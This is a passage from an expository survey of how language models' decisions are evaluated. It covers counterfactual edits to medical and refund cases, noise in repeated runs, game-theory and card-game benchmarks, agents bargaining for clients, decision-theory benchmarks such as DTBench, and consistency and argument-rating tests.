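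One edit can also require others. If the tester changes the case so that Anna confirmed this morning, they also have to delete a note saying the clinic has heard nothing from her since she booked. In general, an edit should change the effects of the altered fact but leave its causes alone. *CoBe* (Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues) tests whether models can do this. In one story, a surgeon sees a broken thigh bone on a scan and schedules an operation. When asked to rewrite the story as if he had recommended physiotherapy, Claude Opus 4.7 removed the fracture. It should have kept the fracture and had the staff question his decision. Frontier models averaged 54% on 2,377 such tasks, so testers should check any edits a model makes.

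A careless edit can make a reasonable response look like bias. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a sentence about a patient's race and sex to 150 medical exam questions, and the answers changed in 20.3% of comparisons. But the added sentence also gave the patient's age as 45 unless the question opened with another age, even if the case was about a newborn. Some models may have been responding to that contradiction.

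### Relevant changes that models miss

On MedEinst, GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the original cases correctly, but it got both the original and the edited version right in only 15.8% of pairs. Of the cases it had diagnosed correctly, it kept the old diagnosis after the edit in 52% and gave the correct new one in 29%. In the remaining 19% it switched to another wrong diagnosis, so counting every change as a success would have overstated its sensitivity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the old diagnosis less often (43%) but also got fewer pairs right (12.4%).

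The pairs are harder than ordinary medical cases because even the original cases had two nearly equal candidate diagnoses. The benchmark also has no irrelevant edits, so it cannot measure how often a model changes its diagnosis for no good reason.

Models probably miss some changes because they recognise a familiar problem and give the familiar answer. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes models that treated the statement "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" as a typo and solved that puzzle anyway. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tried to correct this by showing models examples of altered problems. They improved, but a gap of more than 30% remained between altered and original problems.

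Newer models do much better when written rules state which facts matter. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested decisions about eligibility and insurance coverage. Frontier models answered all 43 scenarios in one rule set correctly. On 20 cases designed to be difficult, Claude Opus 4.7 failed two, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed one each. The errors came mainly from exceptions nested inside other exceptions. These results suggest that models miss relevant facts less often when they don't have to work out for themselves which facts are relevant, although the cases were not edited pairs.

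### Irrelevant changes that alter decisions

A framing effect occurs when describing the same facts differently changes a decision, for instance saying that Anna has a 76% chance of attending after a call instead of a 24% chance of not attending. An order effect occurs when the decision changes because the same facts are presented in a different order.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested both kinds of error in models that judge whether an AI agent has broken a safety policy. Rewriting the policy without changing its meaning altered up to 9.1% more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt did. Of these rewrites, moving the exceptions to the front had the largest effect in three of the four main models. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always in the expected direction. These figures suggest that the judges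 can mostly tell meaningful changes from meaningless ones, although Weng and colleagues conclude that they cannot.

Models also change medical diagnoses when the relevant facts stay the same. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), repeating evidence, paraphrasing it or adding irrelevant text changed between 8% and 32% of diagnoses, depending on the model and the edit. In *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), by contrast, telling models which of two patients had an odd case number did not systematically shift who received treatment.

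In the study by Gourabathina and colleagues, GPT-4o was about as accurate as physicians on the original triage cases (91.7% against 90.5%). Its accuracy fell by 10 points when the patient's description was made more colourful. On the cases where most physicians did not change their recommendation, its accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 points across all four kinds of edit, while that of two smaller models fell by 13 and 14. The physicians' own accuracy barely changed on those cases, largely because of how the team selected them.

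In a more recent study of refund decisions, *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a written policy, a request and three similar past cases. They chose 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied, then changed only the decisions recorded for the past cases. In one request, a customer wanted a refund for a game that had lost its advertised co-op mode. DeepSeek never approved it in six tries when the past decisions were denials, and always approved it when they were approvals. On average, changing the past decisions to approvals raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 42 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 33.

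Whether this is an error is debatable. The prompt told the models to apply the written criteria to the facts, but some of the policies leave room for discretion, and a refund desk has good reasons to treat similar customers alike. Another result is harder to defend. When Yao and colleagues removed the recorded decisions, DeepSeek approved requests 26 points less often if the past cases deserved approval than if they deserved denial, perhaps because the new request looked weak by comparison. The drop was about the same whether human annotators would have approved or denied the request, but this comparison is imprecise because only 40 requests were annotated.

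### Separating wording from noise

One objection to all these results is that language models choose their words partly at random, so some decisions would change even without any edits. This matters most in close cases. When *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) repeated an AI judge's comparisons with the same prompt, the outcome changed in 43.4% of the cases that the judge had rated as ties, but in only about 5% of those where it had a strong preference.

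Repeated runs can measure this noise. Suppose the AI advises phoning Anna in a share $p$ of runs with her original record and a share $q$ with the typo. The chance that one run of each disagrees, minus the average chance that two runs of the same version disagree, is

$$\bigl[p(1-q)+q(1-p)\bigr] - \bigl[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\bigr] = (p-q)^2$$

If $p$ and $q$ are both 80%, the two versions disagree 32% of the time, all because of noise. If the typo lowers $q$ to 50%, they disagree 50% of the time, and noise accounts for 41 of those 50 points. The remaining 9 points make a 30-point fall in the advice to phone look small, so comparing $p$ and $q$ directly is clearer. Testers should also rerun both versions, because rerunning only the original can hide even a very large effect. If $p$ is 50%, two runs of the original disagree half the time, and so do one run of the original and one of the edited record,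 whatever $q$ is.

Noise does not explain the refund results. On 45 of the requests, Luna gave the same decision in all six runs without past cases. Changing the recorded decisions still moved its approval rate on those requests by 27 points. Noise may explain more of the changes in the safety verdicts. When Weng and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, rewording the policy changed no more verdicts than rerunning the prompt did. They count 31% of Sol's changes as unreasonable because they occurred on clear-cut cases, but rerunning the prompt might have produced just as many.

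Even when editing a fact changes a model's answers more than rerunning the same prompt does, the fact itself may not be the cause. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that swapping a patient's gender changed 14.9% of a model's answers to medical questions, but paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1%. They also reanalysed *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), an earlier triage study by some of the researchers behind *Sense and Sensitivity*. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, task and model, the edit had a larger effect than repeated runs would produce, but in 12 of those 14 the effect was not significantly larger than that of a paraphrase that altered a similar amount of text. The data covered only 100 cases, so the reanalysis could have missed a smaller effect of gender or tone.

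This weakens the claim that the models are especially sensitive to gender, but it doesn't make their decisions more reliable. If a synonym changes the advice a patient gets, that advice is still arbitrary. Taking the majority of several runs reduces random noise, but it cannot remove a consistent response to wording, because every run uses the same words. A clinic could instead give the AI several paraphrases of a close case and, if the answers differ, have a person decide.

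Counting changed decisions can also miss a real effect. When Yang and colleagues changed the gender in short biographies from male to female, Qwen3-32B gave a lower probability that the person was a professor rather than a nurse. The shift was highly significant, but the share of answers that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher than with paraphrasing, because most answers were far from the boundary between the two.

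Repeated runs also have to happen close together in time. *Confidently Wrong* reports that several results for frontier models did not replicate six weeks later with the same prompt and test software. If a tester ran the original case in one month and the edited case in the next, a change in the model could look like a response to the edit.

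## Strategic reasoning: deciding when others respond

In the examples so far, the clinic's patients have not reacted to its rules. Suppose 60 of every 100 patients confirm their appointments and 95% of those come, while only half of the other 40 do. The clinic's AI suggests double-booking the slots of patients who don't confirm. When patients learn this, 20 of the 40 start confirming to protect their slots, though they are no more likely to come than before. Now only 84% of confirmed patients come, and an AI that still expects 95% has failed to predict the effect of its own advice.

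When others respond, the best choice depends on what they will do, which may depend on what they expect the decision-maker to do. Game theory, the study of such situations, offers several standards for a good decision, and the same systems can rank differently under each.

### Best responses and equilibrium

A best response is the choice with the highest expected payoff given what the other players do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so no player can gain by changing only their own.

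Suppose Rose picks a row of the table below while Colin picks a column, and neither sees the other's choice. Colin then pays Rose the amount shown where the row and column meet. This is a zero-sum game, because whatever one player gains the other loses.

| | Colin picks left | Colin picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Rose picks top | 2 | −1 |
| Rose picks bottom | −1 | 1 |

If Rose always picks top, Colin can always pick right and win 1 each time, so she needs to be unpredictable. If she picks top with probability $p$, her expected payoff is

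$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1 \quad \text{against left}$$
$$-p + (1-p) = 1 - 2p \quad \text{against right}$$

Raising $p$ increases her expected payoff if Colin plays left and lowers it if he plays right. Her worst-case payoff is therefore highest when the two payoffs are equal, at $p = 0.4$, where she expects 0.2 whatever Colin does. Colin can hold her to 0.2 by picking left 40% of the time, so 0.2 is the value of the game and the two 40/60 strategies form an equilibrium.

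Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent gains against a strategy, compared with the value of the game. If $A$ is the payoff table and $v$ its value, the exploitability of Rose's strategy is

$$v - \min_j\,(p^{\top}A)_j$$

where the second term is her expected payoff against the column that is worst for her. Playing 50/50 earns her 0.5 against left but 0 against right, so it guarantees only 0 and has an exploitability of 0.2.

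| Rose's strategy (top/bottom) | Guaranteed payoff | Exploitability | Payoff if Colin tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40/60 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 50/50 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Always top | −1 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

### When equilibrium is the wrong standard

If Colin tosses a coin, the most exploitable strategy in the table earns Rose the most, and playing the equilibrium would give her a regret of 0.3. Exploitability is a good standard when the opponent is skilled or can learn, but against a weak opponent who won't adapt, it gives Rose a better score for earning less than she could.

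Equilibrium can be an even worse standard when players can gain by cooperating. In *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had seven language models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got nothing. The game lasted at most 15 rounds, and the players did not know exactly when it would end. In equilibrium both players always defect, because nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last possible round, so nobody has a reason to in the round before it, and so on back to the first. The models cooperated about 70% of the time. Two players who always cooperate earn three times as much as two who follow the equilibrium, so it would be odd to score the models' cooperation as a failure of reasoning.

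Some games also have several equilibria. For example, everyone can drive on the left or everyone can drive on the right, but a driver who keeps left where everyone else keeps right will crash. Rose's guarantee applies to two-player zero-sum games, which is one reason benchmarks use so many of them.

### Games without names

Early suites such as GTBench and TMGBench, both from 2024, tested models mostly on well-known games or on small games wrapped in stories. A model may have read the solution to the prisoner's dilemma thousands of times. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore used unnamed games with random payoffs. It asked Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that did perfectly on textbook games, for both players' strategies. The model found a good enough answer in at least one of four attempts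 for 34% of games with two options per player, 18% with three and 2% with five.

Nie and colleagues set a fairly lenient pass mark. They add up what each player could gain by switching to a best response, divide by twice the range of the payoffs, and count anything below 0.10 as a success. In Rose and Colin's game, a 50/50 mix by both players would score 0.083 and pass. A simple rule that always picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad passed on 72%, 74% and 28% of the same games, so the model did much worse than a player who never mixes.

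These results are limited evidence about stronger models, or even about how well this one could reason. The model had to reply with only probabilities in a fixed format. When the team tried a larger model, Qwen3-32B, only 8% of its replies were usable, and they don't treat its score as a test of reasoning.

After training on solved games with two and three options, the small model passed 61% of the five-option games, or 33% counting only its first attempt. It still failed almost every game with 12 options, but it passed 95% when the team made the games by taking a three-option game and giving each player nine more options that no sensible player would choose. The number of options is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. Very large random games can also be easy, because in some of them choosing every option with equal probability is close to an equilibrium.

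### Generated card games

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tests much stronger models on whole games with several moves and hidden cards. A program generates new two-player card games by varying the deck, the betting rounds, the auctions and the chances to peek at an opponent's hand, and rejects games that are lopsided or too long. From 2,000 acceptable games, the team chose 50 that differed as much as possible, and twelve models played over 40,000 matches. Each pair of models played each deal twice, swapping seats, so that neither could win just by having the better position.

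The score is the average margin in chips, which can differ from the win rate. If Colin tosses a coin, Rose wins half the time with either row, but she averages 0.5 with the top row and 0 with the bottom. When Shadarevian and colleagues ranked the models by wins instead of chips, the order changed somewhat. Either score also depends on the other players in the pool. If many are weak, whoever exploits them best has an advantage.

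GPT-6 Astra came first, at 0.72 chips a game above the average of the twelve, but its lead over GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro was too small to be reliable. Llama 3.3 70B was last, at 2.56 below. To see where each model gains or loses, the team measured every game on five axes by simulating simple players:

| Axis | What a high value means |
|---|---|
| State space | A player can face many different situations. |
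| Temporal contingency | The best move now depends on how the rest of the deal unfolds. |
| Opponent dependence | The best move depends on who the opponent is. |
| Information | Planning around one's own hidden cards brings a large gain. |
| Precision | A slightly wrong bet costs a lot. |

A model's capability profile shows how its strength changes along each axis when the others stay the same. Gemma 4 31B was about average overall but did better in games where hidden cards mattered more. Of the axes, temporal contingency separated the models most. The gap between the best and worst models was 1.8 chips in the third of games with the least temporal contingency and 5.0 chips in the third with the most. Higher stakes may explain some of this increase, because a similar widening on the eight hardest games fell from a factor of 1.7 to 1.35 after adjusting for the size of the payoffs.

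Only 11 of the 60 slopes in the profiles were statistically significant, and the three newest models were tested against only one opponent in most games, so small differences between profiles deserve little weight. The profiles also depend on which axes are chosen. Shadarevian and colleagues used six in an earlier version, including risk and brittleness.

The team could calculate an exact equilibrium for 27 of the games. Five frontier models broke even against it, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips a deal. The five models' result is impressive, but breaking even is easier than playing the equilibrium. If Colin plays his equilibrium strategy, Rose expects 0.2 from either row, so she would break even by always playing top. Such a match reveals only moves that are bad against an equilibrium opponent. Where the equilibrium requires a player to mix, the strongest models gave almost the same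 answer every time. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips a deal from this, but they assume that the model's other moves follow the equilibrium. An opponent who met the same model many times might gain more. The tournament could not test this because every match was a single deal and the models had no memory of earlier ones.

A further experiment tested whether models can exploit a predictable opponent, a skill that distance from equilibrium does not measure. Three models wrote programs that played 20 of the games by fixed rules, and other models then played against these programs, with or without a description of those rules. Models did better by 0.72 chips a game when they saw the rules. For five games, the team could calculate the best and worst possible responses, which were scored 1 and 0. GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 with the rules and 0.81 without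 them (scores above 1 come from luck in the deals). Llama scored 0.53 either way, so it apparently could not use the information.

More reasoning seems to help a little. All four model families won more chips with a larger thinking budget, although the gain was significant only for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, tested 22 older models and found that longer reasoning did not consistently improve their decisions.

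### Fitting a level of rationality

Jia and colleagues also object that most evaluations rely too heavily on Nash equilibrium. People rarely play it exactly, and an alternative is to measure how closely a player's choices track the payoffs. Quantal response equilibrium assumes that players make mistakes but make costly mistakes less often. If $U(a)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$, the probability of choosing it is

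$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda U(b)}}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the player chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows they come closer to always choosing the best response. In equilibrium, each player chooses this way given the others' actual choice probabilities. If Colin tosses a coin, top is worth 0.5 to Rose and bottom is worth 0, so she picks top 62% of the time at $\lambda = 1$ and 99% of the time at $\lambda = 10$. Researchers estimate $\lambda$ by finding the value that best fits the choices they observed.

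Estimates of $\lambda$ for people mostly fall between 1 and 2.5. Pechon-Elkins and Chun fitted $\lambda$ to a bluffing game in which each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. The estimates for the seven models, mostly small or fast ones, fell between 0.05 and 0.61, which would make their play close to random.

The low estimates may partly be an artefact. If Colin plays his equilibrium strategy, both rows are worth 0.2 to Rose, so the formula predicts 50/50 at every $\lambda$ and we can't infer her rationality from her choices. Pechon-Elkins and Chun suggest that this happened because the models' average bluffing rate with low numbers approached the 34% of an approximate equilibrium. But the models differed widely. Over all rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed 73% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 11%, both far from 34%.

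Comparing $\lambda$ with values estimated for humans is also risky because $\lambda$ depends on the payoff units. If every payoff doubles and behaviour stays the same, $\lambda$ halves. Pechon-Elkins and Chun acknowledge that nobody has checked the human scale on their versions of the games.

Fitted rationality did not predict which models won, either. Claude Haiku and Kimi K2 had almost the same $\lambda$ in the bluffing game, yet Haiku had the highest rating of the seven models and Kimi the lowest. When the experimenters replaced the game's story with a formal description of the same rules, Haiku's bluffing rate fell from 59% to zero. That makes it hard to treat any of these numbers as a stable trait of the model. Fitted $\lambda$ seems more useful for predicting how a model will behave in a particular game than as a general score for strategic skill.

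### Bargaining for a client

An AI that acts for someone else should be judged partly by what the client gets. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in May 2026, has AI agents arrange meetings and buy products for a user, while another AI represents the other side. It scores the outcome by the share of the available value that the agent wins for its client. Suppose the clinic's AI is buying a spare part for the scanner. The clinic would pay up to 10,000 francs and the seller would accept as little as 8,000, though neither knows the other's limit. The score for a price between those limits is

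$$\frac{10{,}000 - \text{price}}{10{,}000 - 8{,}000}$$

so a deal at 9,800 francs scores 0.1. A test that only checked whether the AI had bought the part would count this as a complete success.

An agent might also accept the first offer it gets and be lucky. A second score, due diligence, therefore compares each of the agent's steps with what a fixed procedure for a competent negotiator would have done, such as checking the calendar first and conceding only when better options have run out. With a cutoff of 0.5 on both scales, every task falls into one of four groups:

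| | Careless process | Careful process |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | Lucky | Robust |
| Poor outcome | Negligent | Ineffective |

The four models tested nearly always completed the task, but in the marketplace they gave away almost all the available value. GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of marketplace tasks, while GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were ineffective in about 90%. An outcome score alone would not have distinguished these two kinds of failure. Telling GPT-5.4 to push for its client raised its outcome score by 0.12 in the marketplace and by 0.21 in scheduling, where results were already better.

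A score of 1 is not a realistic expectation, since the seller's limit is secret and an even split scores 0.5. The buyers' poor results may also have less to do with skill than it seems. Gemini 3 Flash played the seller in every test and took nearly everything, but it did just as badly as the other models when it was the buyer. The buyer's role must put these models at a disadvantage, perhaps because the seller always spoke first and asked for more than the buyer's limit. A fairer test would have each model play both roles, as the card-game tournament did.

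Training can improve such results. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a small model booked a meeting 92% of the time before it was trained on scheduling, but 63% of its games ended with no value for its client, and only 16% secured one of the client's favourite times. Training taught it to turn down poor slots and hold out for better ones. Whether that is good advocacy depends on the client's relationship with the counterpart. Microsoft acknowledges that its scoring is the same for everyone, although pushing a senior colleague too hard over a meeting time could harm the client more than the better slot helps.

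### Newcomb-like problems

When Gemini 3 Flash bargained with Gemini 3 Flash, each side was dealing with a near copy of itself. Copies of a model tend to make similar choices in the same situation, so an agent's decision is evidence about what its copy will do. Decision theorists disagree about whether the agent should take this evidence into account when deciding.

Suppose two copies of an AI play a single prisoner's dilemma. They get 1 point each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by its effects, and the AI's choice cannot affect the copy's. If the copy cooperates with probability $q$, cooperating has an expected value of $2q - 1$ and defecting has an expected value of $2q$. Under causal decision theory, the AI should therefore defect, because defecting is 1 point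 better for any $q$.

Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what one should expect on learning that one has chosen it. If the copy makes the same choice with probability $m$, cooperating is worth

$$m - (1-m) = 2m - 1$$

and defecting is worth $2(1-m)$. Cooperating is better whenever $m$ is above 75%.

Both theories maximise expected utility, but they interpret the probability of an outcome "if one chooses $A$" differently. Evidential theory uses $P(o \mid A)$ and causal theory uses $P(o \mid do(A))$, the same distinction as between the clinic's records and the effect of its calls. The causal reading was clearly right for the clinic. It is much less obviously right when the players are copies of each other, because two causal reasoners will both defect and get nothing, while two evidential reasoners will cooperate and get 1 each.

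The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which gives the class its name. A very reliable predictor puts 1,000 dollars in a clear box. It puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it has predicted that the player will leave the clear box behind. Under evidential theory, the player should take only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always find the million. Under causal theory, the player should take both, because the predictor has already filled the boxes and the clear one adds 1,000 dollars either way.

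### Competence and attitude

DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) tests how well models reason about such problems. It has 407 multiple-choice questions with agreed answers and 130 questions about attitudes, without agreed answers. Caspar Oesterheld, a decision theorist, wrote most of the questions, and a second specialist checked the answers. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the 407 right, with Claude Opus 5 answering where Fable refused. Guessing would get 40%, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. The benchmark can still identify weak models, but it can barely distinguish between the best ones.

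*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) quotes a DTBench question in which two exact copies play a prisoner's dilemma and the model must choose between "cooperate" and "defect". This is an attitude question, about what one ought to do. Asking what causal decision theory recommends in the same game would test competence, since the answer is "defect" whether or not one accepts the theory. If a benchmark counted "cooperate" as the correct answer to the attitude question, a model that understood both causal decision theory and its rival perfectly but favoured the causal one would lose marks for its view. Cooper and colleagues therefore leave attitude questions out of their index, a combined score for reasoning about questions that evidence cannot easily settle.

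The questions are sometimes hard to sort. In one example from the same paper, a gene causes people both to wake up late and to have heart attacks. The paper labels whether waking up late causes heart attacks as an attitude question. It looks like a factual question whose answer is no, although the label may be a mistake.

*every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* recounts a 2024 finding by Oesterheld and others that models which reasoned better about decision theory were also more likely to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. Agreement among more capable models is one argument for treating an attitude as correct, but it is weak evidence here because models may learn both the skill and the opinion from the same texts. A score that combined skill and opinion could not show whether the two are correlated.

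Attitudes can also shift under training that never mentions decision theory by name. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a large open model, on 32 scenarios resembling the game between copies. For each scenario the model made 16 attempts. The researchers graded each attempt by the points it would earn on average against the others, then reinforced those that beat the group's average and discouraged the rest. If a share $c$ of a large group cooperates, then

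$$\text{cooperators earn } 2c - 1, \quad \text{defectors earn } 2c, \quad \text{and the average is } c$$

Cooperators therefore never score above the average, which defectors always match or exceed. Even when three-quarters of the attempts cooperate, a defector earns 1.5 points and a cooperator 0.5. The training keeps favouring defection until everyone defects and earns nothing, although each would earn 1 point if everyone cooperated.

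After 70 rounds of this, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory when asked which theory is correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers switched from agreeing only with evidential theory to agreeing only with causal theory, and 2 switched the other way. A benchmark that mixed attitudes with competence could have recorded this shift as a change in skill.

The researchers chose the set-up to produce the effect with few resources, and they warn that it may be much weaker in ordinary training, where models rarely play against exact copies. The change in Kimi's attitude also depended on how they worded the question. Kimi agreed that cooperating with a copy is irrational in 0 of 20 tries before training and 18 afterwards. But when asked whether LessWrong, an online forum whose members mostly favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it answered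 no every time, before and after training. A single question about a model's decision theory could therefore have missed the change.

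## Judging decisions whose outcome cannot be checked

Suppose the hospital that owns the MRI scanner asks an AI whether to build a large scanning centre, which makes sense only if patients still need many scans in 2045. Nobody will know for two decades whether demand held up, and even then a single outcome would be little evidence of whether the AI's probability was right. If the hospital does not build, nobody will ever learn how busy the centre would have been. A calibration test does not help, because it needs many forecasts whose outcomes are already known.

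Other questions, such as what makes a voting system fair, have no outcome. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question "conceptual" if people have no access to a true answer and no accepted method for finding one, but can still make progress by debating arguments. Without an outcome to check against, researchers test whether an AI's answers are consistent with each other, whether it rates arguments as experts do, or whether its choices follow a stated rule.

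### Consistent answers

Let A be the claim that demand for MRI scans will halve by 2045, and B the claim that a cheap blood test will replace many of them. A tester asks for the probability of A in one run and of "A and B" in another, so that the AI cannot adjust one answer to fit the other. A is true whenever A and B are both true, so

$$P(A) \ge P(A \text{ and } B)$$

Suppose the AI gives A a 20% chance and "A and B" a 30% chance. The tester does not have to wait until 2045 to know that at least one of these numbers is wrong, and that the two errors add up to at least 10 percentage points. If the AI had said 25% both times, the sum of its two Brier scores would have been lower (better) whatever happened:

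| What happens by 2045 | Score for 20% and 30% | Score for 25% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Demand does not halve | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Demand halves, but not B | 0.730 | 0.625 |
| Demand halves, and B | 1.130 | 1.125 |

People make this mistake too. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy, and it probably happens because extra detail can make a story more believable.

Consistent answers can still be badly wrong. One consistency check is whether an AI rates "A and B" as no more likely than A alone. An AI that gives A a 90% chance and "A and B" an 80% chance passes, and so does one that says 5% and 2%, but they cannot both be right about A. An AI could even pass by answering 50% to everything. It would fail a check on three outcomes of which only one can happen, because its probabilities would add up to 150%. A benchmark therefore needs several types of consistency check.

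ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), which Cooper and colleagues introduced in August 2026, has nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types, which apply either to probabilities or to preferences. For example, an AI that prefers X to Y and Y to Z should not prefer Z to X. Models wrote the constraints and an automated process screened them. The team checked and approved 567 by hand, and only those count towards the index described below. The manual check matters because a faulty constraint would penalise an AI for being consistent.

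One objection is that the answers come from separate runs. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026), which asks models for the probability of a claim and then of its opposite, notes that probability theory alone does not require separate runs to agree. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that inconsistent answers show only that the model's beliefs are incoherent, that the test measures them inaccurately, or both. A failed check is therefore weak evidence about what a model believes. This matters less to the hospital, because it will act on the stated numbers and now knows that at least one of them is wrong.

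Random variation matters more, because 20% and 19% will often come out in the wrong order if an AI's answers vary by a few points between runs. As with edited cases, the tester needs to run each question several times.

### Expert ratings of arguments

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) tests whether a model can tell good arguments from bad ones without requiring anyone to know which conclusion is right. It contains 560 short texts that each defend a position, 1,461 arguments against them, and 2,140 expert ratings of those arguments. The topics include ethics, decision theory, politics and AI risk. Experts rate each argument from 0 to 1 on seven scales, including how central its target is to the position, how strongly it attacks that target, and how good it is overall.

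One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection fails because the premise only reports what someone believes, and three experts rated the critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall. Another critique objects that the second premise is not purely factual, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. A reader can see the difference between the two critiques without knowing whether moral conclusions ever follow from facts, but Claude Opus 4 missed the difference and gave the first critique 0.9.

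Epoch AI explains that a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Correlation ignores a constant error, so rating every argument 0.2 too high would not lower a model's score. Measuring the size of the errors instead would largely reward models for rating most of the arguments as weak. The average rating in the 2025 version was a little over 0.3, and only a few frontier models had a smaller squared error than a rater who gave every argument that average.

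The experts agree with each other more than models agree with them. On 209 arguments in the 2025 version, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's by an average of 0.139 on a weighted combination of the scales, while ratings by GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed from Cooper's by 0.208. In a separate test, four to six people rated about 50 arguments independently and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. Their initial ratings differed from the final average by 0.08 to 0.13, and GPT-5's differed by 0.17. This comparison slightly favors the people, since each person's own ratings formed part of that average.

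This agreement does not show that the benchmark measures good judgement, because like-minded people would also agree. Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, and four of the six people in the discussion test had helped write the paper. Cooper and colleagues reply that people with different worldviews can agree about an argument more easily than about its conclusion. In their test, the raters largely agreed on the strength of one argument while holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. Most of the hard disagreements arose because raters interpreted a text differently. The researchers accept that some subjectivity remains and that other raters might have produced different results.

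Their reply is convincing for cases like Aunt Dahlia's, where the mistake is logical, but weaker for arguments that depend on intuition. One text in the dataset claims that selecting an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique relies on the view that an act is bad only if it is bad for a particular person, and on the fact that the child would not otherwise have existed. Many people find that view compelling at first, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it, and the raters did not always agree on how much those objections should count. Asking philosophers from a different tradition to rate the same arguments would be a better test than collecting more ratings from the same circle.

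A model might also score well by recognising who wrote an argument, because model-written arguments are mostly weak and long ones by the experts are almost always strong. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* provides some evidence on this from Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model. Before training on expert ratings, the model gave scores of at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written critiques in one test set that an expert considered nearly worthless, and to 10% of the equally bad human-written ones. After training, it gave none of them such a high score. The overall improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model had probably learned more than to give a certain style low scores.

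LMCA measures something narrower than the ability to judge a strategy. An AI that recognises a bad objection to the scanning centre may still be unable to think of a good one, or of a better plan. The dataset can also test arguments that models write, with another model as the grader, but the published scores do not yet include such tests.

### Choices that follow a stated rule

If a question states all the probabilities and payoffs, maximising expected utility determines the correct answer, so a model's answer can be judged without observing an outcome. *STEER* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2024) is an early set of tests built on this principle. It lists 64 elements of economic rationality and covers 49 of them with 24,500 multiple-choice questions. One question compares a job that pays $82,500 with one that pays $75,000 and has a 50% chance of a $20,000 bonus. The second job has the higher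 expected salary, at $85,000. Other questions test whether a model will keep funding a failing project because of the money already spent.

GPT-4 Turbo did best of the 14 models but was no better than guessing on the harder topics, from best responses in games onward. These results are too old to describe current systems. The taxonomy is still useful because it shows which skills depend on which others, so a tester can check whether a model fails to choose a best response because it cannot compare payoffs.

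The hospital's decision has no agreed probabilities or payoffs. Even the decision rule is open to dispute. *Measuring AI Decision Quality* (Helzner, 2026) points out that minimising the worst possible loss can lead to a different choice from maximising expected utility. A tester who chooses expected utility as the standard can still estimate how closely an AI follows it by observing many of its choices. Helzner's technical paper, *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, does this with the formula behind quantal response equilibrium, writing $\alpha$ in place of $\lambda$. The higher $\alpha$ is, the more reliably the AI picks the option with the highest expected utility according to its own beliefs and values. Since nobody supplies the payoffs here, the tester has to estimate those beliefs and values as well.

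In simulations, the method recovered $\alpha$ well but could barely separate beliefs from values. An AI that sends many insurance claims for specialist review may think serious cases are common, or it may think missing one is very bad, and its choices look much the same in both cases. Adding choices with known probabilities hardly helped at realistic sample sizes. A high $\alpha$ therefore cannot show that an AI's beliefs or values are sensible, because an AI that reliably pursued the wrong goal would also score very well.

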